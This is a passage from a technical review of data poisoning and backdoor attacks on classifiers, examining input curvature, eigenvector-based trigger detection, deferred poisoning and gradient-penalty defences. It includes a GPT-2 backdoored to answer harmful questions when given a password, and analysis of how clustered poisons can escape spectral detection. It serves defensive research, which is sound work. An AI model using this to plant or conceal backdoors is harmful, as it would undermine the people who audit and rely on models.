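where ε is the poisoning rate. They bound that largest loss by the permitted range along the direction the classifier uses. For sixes and nines, the range is about four times the distance between the class averages. For Enron it is about 100 times that distance, so one extreme email can outweigh many ordinary ones.

These experiments can't test the effect of curvature itself. Most of them use the hinge loss, which is piecewise linear in the input for a linear classifier, so the input Hessian is zero for almost every sample. Suya and colleagues found similar results with logistic regression, whose loss is curved, but they didn't measure that curvature.

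### Fooling a finished model

When an attacker alters the test photograph instead of the training data, the network's weights stay fixed. Low curvature usually helps the defender against this kind of attack, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could make networks more robust by penalising high curvature.

Ramesh and colleagues ranked individual CIFAR-10 images by difficulty, measured as their average input gradient during training, which is related to curvature. They then tested the images with a weak attack that changes each colour value by less than one level out of 255. Accuracy under this attack fell roughly linearly from the easiest training images to the hardest, and the attack also succeeded more often on harder test images.

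A network trained on the easiest 60% of the data got 56.1% of attacked test images right, compared with 49.5% for one trained on a random 60%, but it was less accurate on unaltered images.

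## How poisoning changes curvature, and what a defender can do with it

Poisoned training data changes a network's weights, so it can change the curvature around every image, including those the attacker didn't modify. If the change is large and points towards the trigger, a defender can look for it.

### A kernel model of clustered poisons

Granziol studies this change in kernel ridge regression, which predicts a score for an input by adding up contributions from all the training samples. Very wide neural networks behave in much the same way. The prediction is

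f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with (K + nλI)α = y.

The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are, K lists the similarities among the n training samples, y holds their labels (+1 or −1), and λ is a penalty that keeps the weights α small.

Suppose an attacker plants m identical poisons at one point, ζ, all with the false label +1, and that k(ζ, ζ) = 1. By symmetry, every poison gets the same weight a. If the clean samples have no influence there, each poison's equation is (m + nλ)a = 1, so the poisons' total weight, or gain, is

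S = ma = m / (m + nλ).

When nλ = 10, one poison gives a gain of 0.09 and ninety give a gain of 0.9. The gain never exceeds 1, however many poisons are added.

At a triggered test input x₀, the poisons raise the prediction by Δf = S k(x₀, ζ) and give it a slope of size S‖∇k(x₀, ζ)‖. For the squared loss ½(f − y)², the input Hessian is ∇f∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f. The first term has a single non-zero eigenvalue, the squared slope, which Granziol calls the spike, Λ. Dividing Λ by (Δf)² removes S and leaves

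Λ = R(Δf)², where R = ‖∇k(x₀, ζ)‖² / k(x₀, ζ)².

The spike therefore equals a kernel factor times the square of the poison's effect. When there are few poisons, doubling their number roughly doubles the effect and quadruples the spike.

For a Gaussian kernel, k = exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between x₀ and ζ and ℓ is the length scale over which similarity fades. The kernel factor is then r²/ℓ⁴. The table uses ℓ = 1 and a gain of 0.9.

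| Distance r | Effect of the poison, Δf | Spike, Λ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.298 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.158 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.008 |

Moving the poisons from a distance of 1 to 0.1 raises their effect from 0.55 to 0.90 and cuts the spike about 37-fold. The poisons create a rounded hill in the prediction. At a distance of 1, the triggered input is on the steepest part of the hill. At 0.1, it is near the top, where the hill is highest but almost level. Granziol calls this the near-clone case, because the triggered input almost coincides with the poisons.

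A defender can see the spike only if it exceeds the curvature that the clean data produces. If that background is 0.05, the poison at distance 1 becomes visible once its effect passes 0.22. At distance 0.1 the effect would have to pass 2.2, but these poisons can't raise the prediction by more than 1. With a linear kernel, a small distance doesn't hide the poison this way, because the kernel's slope doesn't vanish as x₀ approaches ζ.

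The near-clone case concerns where the poisons end up and does not help an attacker choose which clean samples to poison. Here r is the distance from the triggered input to the poisons, and Λ is a property of the trained model. The formula does not include the carriers' curvature before the attack, so the result is not evidence that low-curvature images carry triggers well.

### What the formula leaves out

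The derivation assumes that the poisons nearly coincide and that they dominate both the prediction and its slope at the triggered input. Real poisons are different photographs that share a trigger. Granziol argues that a network brings them together in its last hidden layer, and measured this on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned. Adding the trigger moved the averages of the nine other classes closer to the average of the target class, from distances of 5.1 to 6.2 down to 1.1 to 1.8. Whether that is close enough for the first assumption depends on the length scale, which Granziol didn't estimate.

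The formula also covers only the first term of the Hessian. Near a peak in the prediction, the slope is close to zero but the prediction still curves, and the second term captures this. In the example, if the clean data add nothing to the prediction, the second term contributes about 0.09 in every direction at distance 0.1, under the attacker's label. The top eigenvalue of the full Hessian is then about 0.10, compared with 0.30 at distance 1, which is a three-fold drop rather than a 37-fold one. Under the true label, −1, the second term is much larger in magnitude, about −1.7 in every direction, and a score such as Tr(H²) would detect it.

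Granziol describes the near-clone case as provably invisible to spectral methods. The proof doesn't go that far, but a narrower claim holds. The second term is nearly the same in all directions, so even large curvature doesn't single out the trigger's direction.

### Looking for the trigger in an eigenvector

The experiments use cross-entropy and look at the top eigenvector of the input Hessian, the direction in which the loss curves most. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) explain that adding a trigger barely changes an image but greatly raises a poisoned network's loss under the true label. If the loss is roughly quadratic, it must therefore curve strongly in the trigger's direction.

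This works well for a simple model. They put a small cross in the corner of 10% of the MNIST digits other than zero and relabelled them as zeros. In a softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, the cross was plainly visible in the top eigenvector. The second eigenvector looked like the top one of a clean model. The backdoor worked on about 80% of the digits that both models normally classified correctly, while accuracy on clean digits fell by only half a percentage point.

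The match was weaker on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network. As Granziol and Flynn reduced the amount of poison, the trigger disappeared from the top eigenvector well before the attack stopped working. Granziol found the same lag in 2026 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an L-shaped trigger. At these lower poison levels, a defender who checks the top eigenvector would miss a working backdoor.

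Near-clones could cause this lag, but the tests can't show that they do. The kernel formula describes the Hessian at one triggered input, whereas the tests average the Hessian over a whole dataset, which can dilute an effect at a few inputs. Softmax saturation could also cause the lag. Suppose a clean frog image has a margin of 5 over "airplane" and the trigger takes it to −5. The loss under "frog" rises by 5.0, but a quadratic approximation at the clean image predicts a rise of only 0.4. Almost all the curvature occurs further along the path, so the Hessian at the clean image doesn't capture it.

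The trigger may also sit in a lower eigenvector, so checking several would help. In some CIFAR-10 networks that Granziol trained with a penalty on the input gradient, the second or third eigenvector matched the trigger best, with a squared cosine of 0.67 to 0.94. Some triggers that people find hard to see are easier to find in the eigenvectors. For example, a slight warping of the image left a grid pattern in the top eigenvector even when only 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

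Granziol and Flynn also fine-tuned a language model, GPT-2, to answer harmful questions only when the prompt contained a password. They then ranked tokens by their size in the top eigenvector. The password's five tokens rose from ranks between 30,000 and 49,000 to ranks between 57 and 97. The largest token in the eigenvector was still about 40 times the size of any of them, so someone who didn't know the password would have many other candidates to rule out.

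A trigger that shows up clearly in an eigenvector is good evidence of a backdoor, but not seeing one is only weak evidence that there is no backdoor. Both papers deal mainly with one fixed trigger shared by all the carriers, and Granziol and Flynn concede that their theory doesn't extend to deep networks.

### One wrong label, or many carriers

The curvature score of Garg and colleagues ranks isolated label errors high because a network has to fit each one as an exception. But if five hundred frog images carry the same yellow square and the label "airplane", the network can fit them all with a single rule, that the square means "airplane". Once it has learned the rule with confidence, the softmax saturates and the curvature falls.

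However, the rule requires a steeper slope. In a two-class model, the curvature along a direction is the squared slope of the margin times q(1 − q), where q is the probability the model assigns to the label. Suppose ordinary features give a slope of 2, while a small trigger needs a slope of 10 to outweigh them. A clean image with a margin of 5 has a curvature of 0.027. A carrier with the same margin has a curvature of 0.66, but one with a margin of 10 has a curvature of only 0.005. Carriers can therefore be flatter or more curved than clean images, depending on how confidently the network fits them.

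Direct measurements are hard to find. Li and colleagues came closest when they computed curvature along the trigger direction in a poisoned network, but they only compared groups of carriers with each other. Comparing the curvature of 500 carriers, 500 randomly mislabelled images and 500 clean images from one poisoned training run could settle the matter.

Training loss gives an indirect answer. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), which proposes a way to train clean models on poisoned data, tracked nine attacks and reports that the average loss on carriers fell much faster than the loss on clean images in the first few epochs, and fastest for the strongest attacks. *BackdoorBench* confirms this in most of its tests. The exception is an attack that uses a small patch. The loss on its carriers fell more slowly than on clean images, possibly because random cropping and similar changes during training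 disrupt the patch.

BackdoorBench also counted forgetting events for a blended trigger on CIFAR-10. Networks forgot carriers less often as the poisoning rate and trigger strength increased, and when both were high, they forgot carriers less often than clean images. So carriers are easy to fit when there are enough of them and the trigger is strong, which makes a low average curvature over training likely. Carriers may look more like isolated label errors when there are few of them or the trigger is weak.

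*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search a suspect text encoder from CLIP, a model that links pictures with captions, for an embedding that triggers a backdoor. The search found similar behaviour in OpenAI's official model, which had no planted backdoor. The method distinguishes the two cases by the loss around the recovered embedding, which is smoother for planted backdoors. The full method reached an F1 score (which combines missed backdoors and false alarms) of 89.9% on 3,600 models. This fits the idea that repeated poisoning creates a flat region around the trigger, although the loss here is the one used in the search, not a classifier's loss on a training sample.

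Evidence about curvature in the weights is mixed, and it doesn't settle how poisoning affects input curvature. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) argues that a backdoor makes the loss less smooth in the weights. In BackdoorBench's measurements, the loss was flatter on triggered images than on clean ones for several attacks but very sharp for others, including the patch attack. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) trained a small network on shrunken MNIST digits, first without and then with a backdoor, and found that the weights changed mostly in flat directions. Granziol and Flynn found that poisoning a logistic regression hardly changed the largest weight curvature but substantially raised the largest input curvature.

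### Poison that raises curvature on purpose

Deferred poisoning directly aims for high curvature. The attacker alters the training images very slightly so that the finished network classifies ordinary images well but is easy to fool later. The attack uses no trigger or target class. In *Deferred Poisoning* (AAAI 2026), He, Tian and colleagues choose alterations that keep the loss low while raising Tr(H²), the quantity that Garg and colleagues estimate.

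The table compares networks trained on clean and on poisoned images. The last column gives the average size of the smallest change that fools the network, as a percentage of the image's length as a vector.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, clean to poisoned | Smallest fooling change, clean to poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72% to 72% | 0.28% to 0.09% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81% to 76% | 1.24% to 0.39% |
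| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 89% to 75% | 1.19% to 0.32% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 95% to 88% | 5.39% to 1.10% |

The poisoned networks are three to five times easier to fool, and random noise also hurts them more. Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of the clean CIFAR-10 VGG-16 from 89% to 80%, and that of the poisoned one from 75% to 45%. He and colleagues describe accuracy on ordinary images as almost unchanged. That is true on TinyImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 poisoning lowered it by 14 points, which anyone who knows what a VGG-16 normally achieves there would notice.

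The evidence that curvature causes the fragility is mostly indirect. He et al. added noise to one image 1,000 times and found that its loss varied far more in the poisoned network. They report how easily the victim networks are fooled, but not the networks' curvature, Tr(H²).

They also tested five backdoor attacks on the CIFAR-10 VGG-16. A backdoor does seem to make a network somewhat more fragile in general, although the paper concludes that it doesn't. With all five attacks, the smallest change that fooled the network was 15% to 46% smaller than for the clean network. A second measure also fell with all five, and a third fell with four. The effect is much weaker than with deferred poisoning, and the backdoored networks were also 2 to 6 points less accurate than the clean one.

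### Auditing a dataset by curvature

Garg and colleagues propose using curvature to audit datasets, and there is a good case for using it to find rare, accidental label errors. Poisoned samples may be harder to find. They share a feature and a label, as do the same-label duplicates that curvature misses, so they needn't conflict with each other.

Suppose 500 of 50,000 images are carriers and an inspector looks at the 1,000 with the highest curvature. If the ranking puts carriers near the top, the inspector finds most of them. If curvature is unrelated to whether an image is a carrier, the inspector finds about ten, and if carriers have unusually low curvature, the inspector may find none. Even ten could be enough when the trigger is visible, since a person who notices the same yellow square on ten mislabelled frogs can search the remaining data for it. Removing only those ten would achieve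 little, because 490 carriers would remain.

Clean-label poisoned images are correctly labeled, so a defender can't find them by looking for wrong labels. Unusual airplane images may well rank high in curvature, but they would with or without a trigger.

Ranking images by curvature fails against deferred poisoning for a different reason. If the attacker has altered the whole dataset, every image may have raised curvature, and a ranking only compares images with each other. The defender would need to compare the average curvature with that of a similar network trained on trusted data.

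### Training on the flattest images

A defender could instead discard the high-curvature images and train on the rest. This removes many accidental label errors, but low-curvature subsets often give lower accuracy than the full dataset. It could also strengthen a backdoor by raising the share of poisoned images. If 500 of 50,000 images carry the trigger and the defender keeps the 5,000 with the lowest curvature, the poisoned share rises from 1% to 10% when all 500 are among those kept, but stays at about 1% when curvature is unrelated to poisoning.

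The same problem arises with loss. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* assumes the opposite, that the samples a network learns fastest are suspicious, and isolates them so that the network can unlearn them. BackdoorBench describes a comparison in which this method isolated 500 images. All 500 were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, and none were when it was 5%. At the 10% rate, a defender who kept the easiest images as the safest would have kept only poisoned ones.

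*Anti-Backdoor Learning* gives two reasons why a simple loss threshold is unreliable. The loss on carriers is low only on average, so some carriers have a high loss, and after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too. Both reasons probably apply to curvature, because loss and curvature measure nearly the same thing among confidently classified images. Low curvature should therefore not count as a sign that an image is safe.

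### Penalising the input gradient

The remaining option is to leave the data alone and change the training. Granziol adds a penalty to the loss,

ℓ(x) + κ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖²,

where κ sets its strength. A small trigger can change the output a lot only if the network responds steeply to it, and the penalty makes steep responses expensive. The table gives accuracy on clean images and attack success on CIFAR with 2% of the data poisoned. Training also included random cropping and flipping, which did little against the attack without the penalty.

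| Strength κ | 90 epochs: accuracy, attack success | 450 epochs: accuracy, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9%, 82.1% | 84.2%, 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2%, 72.0% | 82.3%, 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2%, 6.6% | 79.1%, 70.7% |

After 90 epochs of training, the strongest penalty almost stops the attack, but accuracy is nearly 6 points lower than with the weakest penalty. With five times as much training, accuracy recovers by 4 points and the attack succeeds 71% of the time. This may be because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the network grows confident, so long training can keep the penalty low while the logits still change sharply in response to the trigger.

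Granziol sees signs that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and safety, but any improvement is small. The strongest penalty at 450 epochs gives practically the same result as the middle one at 90. The middle penalty at 450 epochs has the same attack success rate as the weakest one at 90, with accuracy 1.4 points higher. These results don't support the paper's claim to have produced the first networks immune to data poisoning.

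The theory behind the defence also has gaps. Granziol shows that the penalty acts like a longer length scale ℓ. This makes the near-clone condition, r much smaller than ℓ, easier to meet, not harder as Granziol says. In the earlier example, doubling ℓ at a distance of 1 and a fixed gain raises the poison's effect from 0.55 to 0.79 and cuts the spike from 0.298 to 0.039. Both changes help the attacker. Any protection has to come from a lower gain or from clean neighbours, whose influence the model leaves out. In another theorem, the penalty shrinks the largest input gradients during training, but the proof omits the loss, which teaches the network the trigger.

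He et al. penalise curvature as a defence against deferred poisoning. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this raised the smallest input change that fools the network from 0.39% to 1.54%, above the 1.24% of a network trained on clean data. Accuracy fell from 76% to 71%, compared with 81% for the clean network. Standard adversarial training raised the smallest fooling change to only 0.79%, but it increased accuracy to 79%. They didn't test the curvature penalty against backdoors.

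Training settings unrelated to curvature can have similar effects. In Granziol and Flynn's CIFAR-10 runs with 0.1% poison, cutting the learning rate from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered attack success from 77% to 2% and accuracy from 89% to 85%. With 1% poison, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time at both learning rates.

Removing a specific direction, where the defender can do so, may have much smaller side effects. On MNIST, Granziol and Flynn removed the trigger's part of the top eigenvector from each input before classifying it. This blocked most of the attack and barely affected clean digits, without retraining. The method requires the trigger to be visible in the eigenvector, so it is least useful for the backdoors that the CIFAR tests failed to reveal.

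Granziol concludes that no defence can stop poisoning without giving up some of the model's capacity to fit data. The supporting theorem shows that the gradient penalty leaves a larger error on the training set. A larger training error needn't mean lower accuracy on new images, especially when part of the training set is poison. Cinà and colleagues found settings in which classifiers stayed highly accurate on clean test images while backdoors failed. They argue that a model has to become considerably more complex to learn a backdoor, and that strong regularisation can prevent this while leaving enough capacity for the ordinary task. Their detailed evidence comes from simple two-class classifiers, each trained on 1,500 samples, where the ordinary task needs little capacity.
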